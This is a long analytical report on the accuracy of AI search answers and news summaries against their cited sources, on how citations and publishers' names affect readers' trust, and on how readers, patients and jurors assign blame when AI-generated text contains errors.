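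AI answers can become more accurate while the pages they link to support them less often. The AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches and found that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% between the two models. Google objected that the test Oumi used, which OpenAI built, contained wrong information. Errors in the test could distort the accuracy figures, but they matter less when checking whether a linked page supports an answer.

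### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

| Study | Systems tested | Who judged | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Four assistants, December 2024 | BBC journalists | Answers with a significant issue | 51% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | The same four, mid-2025 | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Answers with a significant issue | 45% of answers |
| Xia and colleagues | Three browsers, February–March 2026 | GPT-5.5, with human checks | Sentences the article did not fully support | 17.2% of sentences |
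| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1, with human checks | Claims the cited pages did not support | 11.0% of claims |
| Oumi, reported by The Decoder | AI Overviews with Gemini 3, reported in 2026 | Oumi | Correct answers that the links did not fully back | 56% of correct answers |

The two studies of AI Overviews report very different figures, 11% and 56%, mainly because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers. An Overview typically contains about 12 claims. If each had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, about 75% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹²). Xu and colleagues found that 58% did, a lower share partly because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same Overviews. Their figure is close to Oumi's 56%, although the two studies used different searches and part of the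 match may be luck.

The browser study's results also depend on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. The summaries were 82.8% accurate by sentence, but only 12% of Chrome's, 25% of Edge's and 42% of Comet's had no unsupported sentences. Even the ranking changes, because Edge was the most accurate by sentence while Comet had the largest share of summaries with no unsupported sentences. These figures don't mean the summaries were as bad as the 2024 chatbot answers, because a single harmless piece of added background counts against a summary here, whereas the broadcasters' journalists counted only answers with a significant problem.

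The judges also used different criteria. GPT-5.5 and Grok compared statements with a page, while the journalists also asked whether an answer was fair, complete and up to date. The journalists were judging how AI companies had used their own employers' work. The broadcasters want more control over that use, which gives them a reason to be strict, but their journalists also know the stories well enough to notice distortions that a sentence-by-sentence comparison would miss. Copilot's answer about the Scottish campaign matched its 2022 source closely, so a model that compared the two might well have marked most of it as supported.

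An AI answer can pass every check of its citations and still be wrong, because the page it accurately repeats may be AI-generated and contain another model's mistake. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked the same four assistants that the broadcasters had tested 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classed about 16% of the sources the assistants cited as AI-generated.

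## Whether a trusted name makes readers believe generated text

Readers who believe an unsupported claim with a BBC link beside it might have believed it without the link. In experiments, citations have usually made people trust AI answers slightly more. But researchers do not appear to have tested the same generated text, some of it true and some false, with and without a trusted publisher's name, so it is still unknown how much the name itself increases belief.

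### Judging a text by its source

People often lack the time, knowledge or interest to check a claim. They may instead use a *credibility heuristic*, a quick rule for judging a text by a cue, such as a familiar name, rather than by its content. One such rule is "If the BBC reported it, it is probably true", which fails when software writes the text that appears under the BBC's name.

Two theories of persuasion describe when people use such rules. In the psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people can weigh what a message says, apply quick rules to it, or do both at once. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration-likelihood model similarly distinguishes a central route to persuasion, through the arguments, from a peripheral route, through cues such as the speaker's expertise. Both theories predict that the source matters most to people who cannot or do not want to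 think hard about the message.

In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague gave university students arguments for making final-year students pass an extra exam. They told some students that their own university might introduce the exam the following year, and others that it might do so in ten years. They attributed the arguments either to an expert commission or to a school class. The source's expertise mainly influenced students who would have left before the exam was introduced, while those who might have to sit it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

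A news alert on a lock screen encourages readers to use quick rules, such as trusting a familiar name, because it is one line long, contains no argument to weigh, and usually reaches people while they are doing something else. Someone asking a chatbot about their own medicine has a much stronger reason to think carefully, but if they know nothing about doses, they may also rely on the name beside the answer.

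Readers could also believe generated text because a machine wrote it. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of communication technology, calls this the *machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are more accurate and less biased than people. A reader who assumes this might have believed the Mangione summary because Apple's software wrote it, even without the BBC's name.

Generated text also tends to have layered sources. When ChatGPT cites the BBC, ChatGPT is the nearest source, which delivers the text, and the BBC is the original source, which supplied the information. Researchers who study layered sources ask which of the two readers judge a text by. The BBC link should make little difference to readers who judge by the nearest source, but those who judge by the original may trust the answer as they trust the BBC.

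A lock screen hides these layers. Readers who noticed only the BBC's icon above the Mangione line would have taken the BBC to be its source whichever way they judged, so a name probably matters most in a notification.

### How much sources mattered before AI

Psychologists had measured the effect of a credible source many times before generative AI existed. In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, the average effect ranges from a *d* of 0.35 to 0.42. *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

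Suppose people rate a claim from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.25. A d of 0.4 then means that a credible source raises the average rating by half a point compared with a less credible one. The average person who saw the credible source would be more persuaded than about 66% of the people who saw the less credible one, compared with 50% if the source made no difference.

This is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect in AI answers. The older experiments typically compared a credible source with a doubtful one, whereas a chatbot's answer without a BBC link would usually have no link or a link to another respectable site. That contrast is smaller, so the effect may be too. But many of those experiments also used messages full of arguments, which people could judge apart from the source. A one-line summary doesn't offer such arguments, so the effect could instead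 be larger.

### What citations add to an AI answer

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how references affect trust in AI search answers. In March and April 2024, a sample of 4,927 people that matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity read nine answers each from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one trust score.

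References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. The standard deviation was about 1.25, so the effect on trust was roughly d = 0.07, about a fifth of the average effect of a credible source in studies from before AI.

The evidence for this small effect is also weaker than the main analysis implies. That analysis treated the nine ratings from each person almost as if nine different people had given them, which overstates how much information they contain. On that basis, a result this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. In a stricter check, Li and Aral repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random and recalculated the effect. Differences as large as the observed one appeared in about 3% of these trials for trust and 4% for sharing. The effect is probably real, but another experiment of the same size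 could easily miss it.

The best-known finding from this experiment is that references raised trust whether or not they were valid. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers prepared a version in which they replaced one reference with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. Even people who saw a bad link in their first answer, when they were spending the most time on each page, did not trust that answer significantly less.

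This result is narrower than it sounds. The other references in each answer still worked, so participants never saw an answer with only invented sources. Within the margin of error, a bad link could also have lowered the score by up to about 0.05 points, half of what the references had added. The text itself stayed the same, so the study tested bad links beside ordinary answers, not links that lend support to false ones.

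Two of Google's answers contained errors, so Li and Aral left them out of that test. The answer about how governments fight inflation included tax cuts and extra public spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. References still raised trust in this answer significantly, but they made no significant difference to trust in the other faulty answer, about vaccines for adults. The inflation result is the closest the experiment comes to showing credibility transfer for a false claim, but it rests on a single answer, and the researchers had not set out to test it.

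References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on those who did not work in technology. This fits the prediction that people rely on cues when they find it hard to judge the content. The differences between topics fit it less well. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Many people already have firm views on gun control and immigration, which might explain why references had no significant effect there. That probably doesn't explain the result for vaccine schedules.

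In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered, and a website showed the answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

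Ding and colleagues found a significant difference between answers with no citations and answers with one, but not between answers with one and answers with five. People therefore seem to have noticed whether an answer had a citation, but not how many it had. The effect size is about d = 0.17, but its true value is uncertain because the researchers also treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

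Publishers' names can have had almost no effect on this result, because participants saw only a number after the answer and had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. For the rest, they could not have known which publisher was cited.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but if the citation was random, trust fell by 0.27. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations, but the researchers did not test this difference. They found no significant difference in trust between answers without citations and answers whose random citations participants had checked.

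Random citations also lowered trust by a surprising amount, given how few participants looked at them. If participants noticed a bad citation in only one answer in ten, their trust in those answers would have to fall by almost three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the usual rating for an answer with citations. More likely, the 87 people who got random citations happened to be less trusting than the 110 who got relevant ones, or happened to ask harder questions.

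### A citation and a name are different cues

A citation can increase trust even when the reader doesn't recognize the source. A reader may assume that an answer with references rests on some research, wherever the links lead. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", which would apply to any link. Another interviewee relied on reputation and mentioned knowing that a source had "provided accuracy for years", a reason that applies only to sources the reader already knows.

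The experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues mostly tested whether the presence of a citation raises trust. Their results therefore do not show that readers trust an answer more because it names the BBC. They do suggest that an assistant could gain some trust by citing almost any page, without relying on the BBC's reputation.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found references in 92% of Google's AI answers to questions that were not about Covid. It also found that these answers cited more low-credibility websites than ordinary search results did. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found the opposite, perhaps because they used different searches and a different measure of credibility. If readers' trust depends mainly on whether an answer has links, the quality of the linked sites will have little effect on it.

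### Sources beside true and false answers

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found a much larger effect in a small study. They showed 21 paid online workers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer was based on relevant documents. The other was weaker, either because a model had generated it without source documents or because it covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers then saw the same pair with explanations, such as a list of supporting passages. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

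Besides showing sources, the explanations sometimes included a notice that the weaker answer had "no traceable origin", so workers who chose the other answer may have been reacting to the warning. Few products would put such a notice beside their own text. Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on their choices.

According to Łajewska and Balog, showing sources increased trust only for factual or technical questions. They base this on workers' written comments, which they call preliminary evidence, and not on a statistical test. One worker wrote that sources "are not needed for subjective questions". That makes sense for the study's question about the best Marvel film, which no publisher can settle. But the pattern does not hold everywhere, since Li and Aral found a significant effect for a political question about the police and none for a factual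 one about vaccines.

The comments also show that other cues can compete with a source. Workers often preferred the weaker answer when it was clearer or more practical, and specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy whether or not they were correct. AI summaries tend to be clear and specific even when they are wrong, so some readers might have believed "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under any name.

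Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 participants a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a false answer, which for the drug question gave a starting dose five times too high. Under the answer, some people saw source icons, others saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence, with or without sources, and a control group saw neither.

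Participants were poor at spotting the false answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of false answers at 3.63 on average and of true ones at 3.78. Source icons produced significantly more trust than a confidence percentage did (d = 0.16), but not significantly more than in the control group, which saw no indicator. Because participants found the content so hard to judge, a cue should have had plenty of room to influence them.

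This is compatible with the finding that references raise trust slightly. The source-icon and control groups had about 520 people each, and each person gave a single trust rating before learning the correct answer. A comparison of groups that size can reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.17 or larger, so it would usually have missed one as small as Li and Aral found.

Some of the confidence displays in Warren and colleagues' study described sources in words instead of giving numbers, for instance by saying that plant experts agreed on the advice. Across all the displays, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was smaller for false answers than for true ones. If the increase is the same for both, the displays do not help readers tell true answers from false ones.

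Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the displays no longer affected their trust, and correctness had a very large effect (d = 1.9). Even for the ratings they gave before that, the experiment cannot show how much a well-known publisher adds to trust, because the researchers did not vary whose icon people saw.

### Where the text and its sources appear

A summary's position can influence people, as well as its source. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

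Compared with no summary, summaries about benefits moved people's attitudes in the direction of the text by about d = 0.25, and summaries about harms by about d = 0.27. Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a smaller additional effect, 0.17 for harms and 0.10 for benefits, and only the effect for harms was significant by itself. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

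The summary's content therefore mattered more than its position on the page, and neither effect required a trusted publisher's name. The complaint that a publisher's name makes people believe AI errors should therefore be treated with care, because some of those people would have accepted the same text from Google alone.

The study offers mixed support for the theories of quick judgement. As those theories predict, summaries about benefits influenced people more when they knew little about the topic, but summaries about harms did not have this effect on attitudes. People who trusted AI more in general also moved further towards the summary on several measures, so the nearest source, the AI, seems to have mattered at least to them.

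Li and Aral, however, found little evidence that people generally believe machines are accurate. Participants trusted the same text slightly more when they thought it was an ordinary search result than when they knew AI had written it, although in the stricter check the difference could have been chance. The machine heuristic may describe only some readers well.

The position of the sources can matter too. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four layouts with 394 people: a list that opened on request, cards that appeared on hover, a list at the foot of the answer, and a sidebar that lined sources up with the text. The layouts made little difference to how people rated the system, but only the sidebar increased how much people's agreement with the position they were reading about changed.

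Participants seldom clicked on sources in any of the layouts, so the sidebar may have worked mainly by being visible, which would fit a credibility heuristic. With the more visible layouts, people who used few sources learned less and lost interest, while those who used more sources benefited. Since everyone had sources in some form, the experiment compares ways of showing sources but does not measure the effect of having them.

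### Whether it matters whose name it is

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, came closer to testing the effect of a name. They asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy. Some participants also saw ratings from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage, and some saw an assessment by ChatGPT. A control group saw only the headlines.

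Both kinds of rating made the headlines seem more accurate. Despite the paper's title, GroundNews had the larger effect on perceived accuracy, while ChatGPT had the larger effect on willingness to share. GroundNews's labels describe political leaning rather than truth, so they gave people little reason to find a headline more accurate. Here too, the presence of a rating may have mattered as much as its content.

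The institution's effect also depended on the reader's politics. GroundNews had a strong effect on liberals and moderates but a much weaker one on conservatives, whereas ChatGPT's assessments had similar effects across the political spectrum. If the BBC's name works the same way, it would increase belief in an AI summary among people who trust the BBC, but have little effect or even reduce belief among those who don't. An experiment that reports only the average could then show almost no effect even though individual readers had responded strongly.

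Hoq and colleagues, however, tested ratings added to news headlines, not publishers' names on generated text. Unlike a rating, which is someone else's judgement of a story, a publisher's logo above a summary implies that the publisher wrote it.

Publishers cite a survey that seems to show a far larger effect. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, an association of online publishers. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted its source, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

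Reeves concludes that a trusted publisher's brand "rubs off on the AI interface". The survey cannot establish this, because nobody randomly assigned people to sources they trusted or distrusted. Someone who trusts the BBC may be more trusting in general, and so believe both the BBC and ChatGPT. People may also try to give consistent answers in a survey, and it would be strange to say they completely trust a source but not an answer based on it.

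The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. On the scale used in the experiments, the difference between 90% and 10% would be a d of about 2.6, six or seven times the average effect of a credible source before AI. Most of the gap must come from something other than the name on the answer.

AOP also has an interest in the result, since its members want AI companies to pay for their work, and a name that makes AI answers more believable would be worth more. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), AOP calls the relationship between publishers and AI platforms unsustainable and urges technology companies to act. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong. The survey is good evidence that people say a source matters to them, but not of how much a different source would change their minds.

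Trust in AI answers can also differ from trust in AI brands. In a six-country survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 50% of people who came across AI search answers trusted them, while 18% trusted Google's Gemini and 29% trusted ChatGPT. Part of the difference could come from readers' trust in the cited sources, Google's reputation as a search engine, or many respondents having barely heard of some AI brands.

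### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different parts of the screen and compared them with different alternatives. The table converts their main results to d where possible.

| Study | What the researchers compared | How the source appeared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | References or none | Clickable links | d ≈ 0.07 on trust |
| Ding and colleagues | Citations or none | A number, with the address on request | d ≈ 0.17 on trust |
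| Warren and colleagues | Source icons or no indicator | Icons | No significant difference in trust |
| Łajewska and Balog | Pairs of answers with and without explanations | Passages, links or warnings | Better answer preferred in 55% of comparisons, up from 28% |
| Xu, Dash and colleagues | AI summary at the top or in the middle | Not varied | d ≈ 0.10 to 0.17 on attitudes |

The largest change came from the only study that showed people two answers side by side. People who see one answer with sources and another without will almost certainly notice the difference, and may think the researchers want them to prefer the answer with sources. Chatbot users normally see a single answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that the effects in their study may have been small partly because each participant saw only one kind of display.

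What people already know also matters. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues chose their own questions and may have known many of the answers, whereas few people in the study by Warren and colleagues would have known the right dose of the blood pressure drug. A citation can add little to people's trust in an answer they already know. A cue can have more effect when they don't know the answer, but they may also be wary of the topic. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted medical answers less than other answers, regardless of how they were displayed.

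Most participants also had more time and reason to think than someone reading a notification. Warren and colleagues made people look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and then asked how accurate it was. Asking about accuracy prompts people to examine the content, and the theories of quick judgement predict that the source then influences them less. The BBC's name on a lock screen could therefore have a larger effect than anything in the table, though this theoretical prediction might be wrong if people barely register alerts they glance at.

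Some evidence suggests that a trusted name makes readers more likely to believe a text. Sources influenced what people believed long before AI, and nothing suggests that readers stop caring about them when software writes the text. But the older effect came mainly from comparing good sources with poor ones, while the AI experiments mostly compared text with and without a citation. The two effects shouldn't be added together, and the small effect of citations shouldn't be used to estimate how much the BBC's name increases belief.

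### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would show participants short AI summaries, half of them true and half false, under the BBC's name, an unfamiliar outlet's name or no name. The layout would stay the same so that a citation or icon could not explain any difference between the two outlets. Participants would first rate how much they trust the BBC, because its name may make some people more likely to believe a summary and others less likely.

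The researchers would then compare belief in true and false summaries separately. If the BBC's name raised belief in both by five percentage points, readers might still gain overall, because most summaries in real products are accurate. Given 89 true claims and 11 false ones, readers would on average believe between four and five more of the true claims and about half a claim more of the false ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the subject, because a false belief about a drug matters much more than one about a film.

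With one rating per person, such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, and about 3,200 in each group for d = 0.07. Collecting several ratings from each person would reduce these numbers somewhat, but repeated exposure to obvious errors could make participants more suspicious than ordinary readers.

Google and Apple could easily run a more realistic test, because they decide what millions of people see. As Li and Aral point out, only search companies can test designs on their real users, and they are unlikely to publish the results. Outside researchers can imitate a lock screen or a search page, but their participants know they are in a study.

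## Whom readers blame when the error is found

In the main survey on who is to blame for errors in AI news summaries, a minority blamed the news provider, and more people blamed the AI. Unlike the BBC, people who sign AI-written text, such as doctors replying to patients, have a chance to correct its errors.

### How the BBC and Ipsos tested reactions to errors

The BBC commissioned Ipsos to study how people respond when AI assistants get the news wrong. The resulting report, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), is based on a May 2025 online survey of 2,000 UK adults and six two-hour workshops with 36 people in all.

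Everyone in the survey saw one AI news summary that contained an error. Leading AI assistants had produced the summaries, errors included, so the researchers did not have to invent any. Half the respondents saw only the summary. The other half also read that journalists had checked it and found errors, with a short explanation of the type of error. Ipsos divided each half into four groups of about 250 people, and each group saw a summary with a different problem:

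- a factual error, such as a wrong date
- an opinion presented as a fact
- a sourcing error, such as a link to an article that did not contain the information
- an opinion that the AI had added to the original reporting

Ipsos also measured how quickly people agreed or disagreed with some of the statements. It treats a fast answer as a sign of what someone instinctively feels, which may differ from what they say after thinking.

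### Three questions about responsibility

| Question | AI | Government or regulators | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | AI providers, 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Who is at fault for an error? | The technology, 20%; AI providers, 18% | – | 13% |
| Should the news source be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news? | – | – | 35% quickly agreed |

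The top row is about a duty to prevent errors. Someone can think the BBC should monitor how AI companies use its name and still blame the AI company for a particular error. That may be why 23% said news providers had a duty to prevent errors but only 13% blamed them. If each person could give only one answer about fault, 38% blamed the technology or its provider, about three times as many as blamed news providers. Roughly half then blamed someone else or nobody.

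Taken alone, the 35% figure greatly overstates how many people blame publishers. It comes from a single statement about the news source, and respondents could agree with that statement while holding the AI company far more responsible. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and those who answer quickly have little time to consider how the summary was produced. When the question offered other culprits, less than half as many blamed news providers.

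News coverage can easily lose this distinction. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quoted the 35% and the figures on who should ensure accuracy, but not those on fault. The BBC announced that people who see errors "blame news providers as well as AI developers", which is true but omits the proportions.

Still, 13% of UK adults is several million people, and the BBC did not write the summaries. A publisher may reasonably object to taking even a small part of the blame for them.

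People may also be used to holding the media responsible for AI. In a companion survey from the same spring, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that people still held media brands directly responsible. That survey covered AI in the media more broadly, including newsrooms' own use of it. A broadcaster is clearly responsible for AI text it publishes itself, and some people may not distinguish that from a chatbot's summary of its reporting.

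### Wrong dates and changed meanings

In the workshops, people tended to blame the AI for a technical slip such as a wrong date. When an error changed a story's meaning, for example by misreporting key figures or presenting opinion as fact, their doubts shifted towards the named source and how it worked.

One woman's comment suggests a reason. She asked how the AI could get dates wrong when "so many articles" had the correct ones. She assumed the journalists had been right, so only the AI could be at fault. It is harder to assume this about a slanted sentence, because newspapers sometimes slant their stories and the reader would have to open the article to check whether this one did. If the pattern holds outside the workshops, the Mangione alert was more dangerous to the BBC than a summary with the wrong date would have been.

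Another participant saw the BBC among the sources of a faulty summary and wondered "what's the BBC doing involved in this?" She said it almost made her not want to believe the listed sources. An older woman, who evidently did not blame the BBC herself, said people might begin to distrust it, which was "not really fair for them".

The workshop finding is plausible but rests on 36 people, and BBC and Ipsos do not report how many of them reacted in each way. The summaries also covered different stories, so the topic or the outlet could have caused some of the difference between error types.

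The survey's largest percentages are the shares of people who said an error would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary, not in the publisher: 84% for factual errors, 81% for opinion presented as fact, 76% for sourcing errors and 73% for added opinions. The EBU and BBC give a more relevant figure, that 42% would trust the original source less after errors in an AI summary, though it does not appear in the text of the Ipsos report. But lower trust does not necessarily mean blame. A reader might become wary of anything carrying the BBC's name because it could be AI text, without thinking the BBC had done anything wrong.

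### What the survey leaves open

Ipsos did not vary the publisher's name, so the survey cannot show that the name caused any of the blame. Some of the 13% may be people who distrust the news media and would blame them for almost anything.

Ipsos told some people about the errors and not others, so it could have tested whether discovering an error increases blame. But the BBC and Ipsos give the blame figures only for the whole sample. They do report that after people learned that summaries may contain mistakes, the share who quickly disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points. Learning of errors therefore made people more doubtful of AI, but whether it also made them more doubtful of the BBC is unknown.

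The BBC also has an interest in the result, because it supports the BBC's case for more control over its content. This probably affected the emphasis more than the numbers. BBC and Ipsos conclude that the risk to reputation "concentrates on the named source", although in their figures the AI technology and AI providers each received more blame than news providers.

Whom people blame also depends on which parties they can choose from. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide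 the fault again.

Much of the AI's share of the blame went to the company, but some often went to the user or the victim. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had faulted the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In one scenario, scammers cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and faked a kidnapping. She had supplied the raw material but done nothing wrong. A publisher is in roughly the same position when an AI misreports its articles.

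None of the four cases involved a publisher, so the comparison is only suggestive. But respondents to the BBC survey most often blamed the technology itself. If Ipsos had left that answer out, some of the people who chose it might have blamed news providers instead, raising the share who did so above 13%.

### Could the named source have prevented it?

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed a Path Model of Blame that helps separate fair from unfair blame. When someone causes harm unintentionally, people consider whether that person had an obligation to prevent it and whether they were able to. Nguyen and colleagues found that these factors reliably predicted which party their jurors considered more at fault.

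The BBC's headlines contributed to the Mangione alert, but the BBC could neither check the summary beforehand nor opt out, so by this standard it deserves little or no blame. A workshop participant who thought otherwise said that journalists should review what AI "spits out", which "only takes a couple of minutes". She seems to have assumed that journalists see the text before readers do. Some readers may therefore blame publishers because they misunderstand how the summaries work, and explaining this might reduce the blame.

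Experts whose names appear on AI-generated advice can be even less able to prevent errors, because they may not know the product exists. Grammarly, a program that checks grammar and style, launched a feature called Expert Review in 2025. The feature identified experts relevant to a user's text and suggested edits from their perspectives, according to eWEEK's *Grammarly’s AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent*. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reported that the experts included the novelist Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker and many lesser-known academics, and that none appears to have given permission. At least one of the scholars had recently died.

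Pixel Envy's *Grammarly’s ‘Expert Review’ Feature Presents Fake Advice* quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who discovered "to my surprise that I had become an editor for Grammarly". Grammarly had promised "insights from leading professionals", but a language model wrote them. In March 2026, Julia Angwin, another journalist Grammarly had listed, filed a class action against its parent company, Superhuman, which withdrew the feature.

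Grammarly's disclaimer, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, stated that references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals". But a user could accept that King had no connection with Grammarly and still think the suggestion was his, perhaps taken from something he had written about writing. To prevent this, the disclaimer would have needed to state that none of the experts had written or seen the advice.

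The press accounts are about consent, and no study appears to have measured whom users blamed for bad suggestions. Many users would never have found a reason to blame anyone, because a poor edit isn't contradicted by later events the way a false news alert is contradicted by later reports. A user who disliked the advice might conclude that Pinker was a worse editor than they had thought, and Pinker would have no way of knowing or correcting this.

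### When a doctor signs the draft

Clinicians who sign AI drafts can, in principle, prevent errors. Many hospitals let patients send questions through a website or app, and some now use a language model to draft replies. A clinician reads the draft, edits or discards it, and sends the reply under their own name.

For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023 to rate replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They randomly varied whether a doctor or an AI had written the reply and, separately, whether a notice named a doctor, an AI or nobody as its author.

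People rated the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, 0.30 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. But regardless of who wrote a reply, people were 0.13 points less satisfied when the notice named an AI than when it named a doctor. They rated replies without a notice about the same as replies with a notice naming a doctor. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a patient who found an error in a reply without a notice would probably blame only the doctor. The study could not test this because doctors had checked the AI replies for accuracy.

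In a follow-up survey, the panel's favourite of five notices was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That description is fair if Dr. T. rewrote a draft, but it overstates the doctor's part if Dr. T. only read the draft and sent it.

How much doctors change depends on the setting. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. When editing the drafts directly, the surgeons changed 34 and approved the other 110 unchanged.

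The surgeons caught some serious errors. One draft wrongly told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two are enough. But one surgeon approved a draft that let patients wash their hair after a week, although he would have told them to wait two. He left it because it was "not completely wrong". Patients would have taken the one-week advice as his own.

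The surgeons' answers were nevertheless safer when they used the drafts. Colleagues who did not know how each answer was written judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of those based on directly edited drafts. The answers written from scratch were often very short, and some left out important advice. A doctor who signs AI drafts may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but sometimes give advice that differs from what they would have written.

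Doctors seem to be choosier in real hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts offered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. The drafts were probably less useful there because a real patient's question often depends on details in their records, while a general question about cataracts has a standard answer.

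Checking can also be patchy. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters. These regular users said they checked about 70% of the AI's texts line by line, though people may exaggerate how careful they are, so the true share could be lower. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less. Thirty-six of the regular users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

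### Whether approval makes the blame fair

Patients want someone to be answerable. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it". The physicians agreed that they were responsible but objected that they had no control over how the AI worked. Norwegian patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* thought it easier to hold a person accountable than to blame a machine.

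*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) also reports experiments in which people shift responsibility for a decision shared with an AI towards the person involved, even when they are that person. More people blamed the AI in the BBC survey, but the BBC had not worked with the AI on the summaries, whereas a doctor who signs a draft has taken part in writing the message.

In the Path Model's terms, a doctor who signs clearly has an obligation to prevent errors, but the ability to do so varies. An eye surgeon can spot wrong advice about fasting at a glance, but a doctor may have to check the patient's file to notice an invented test result in a discharge letter.

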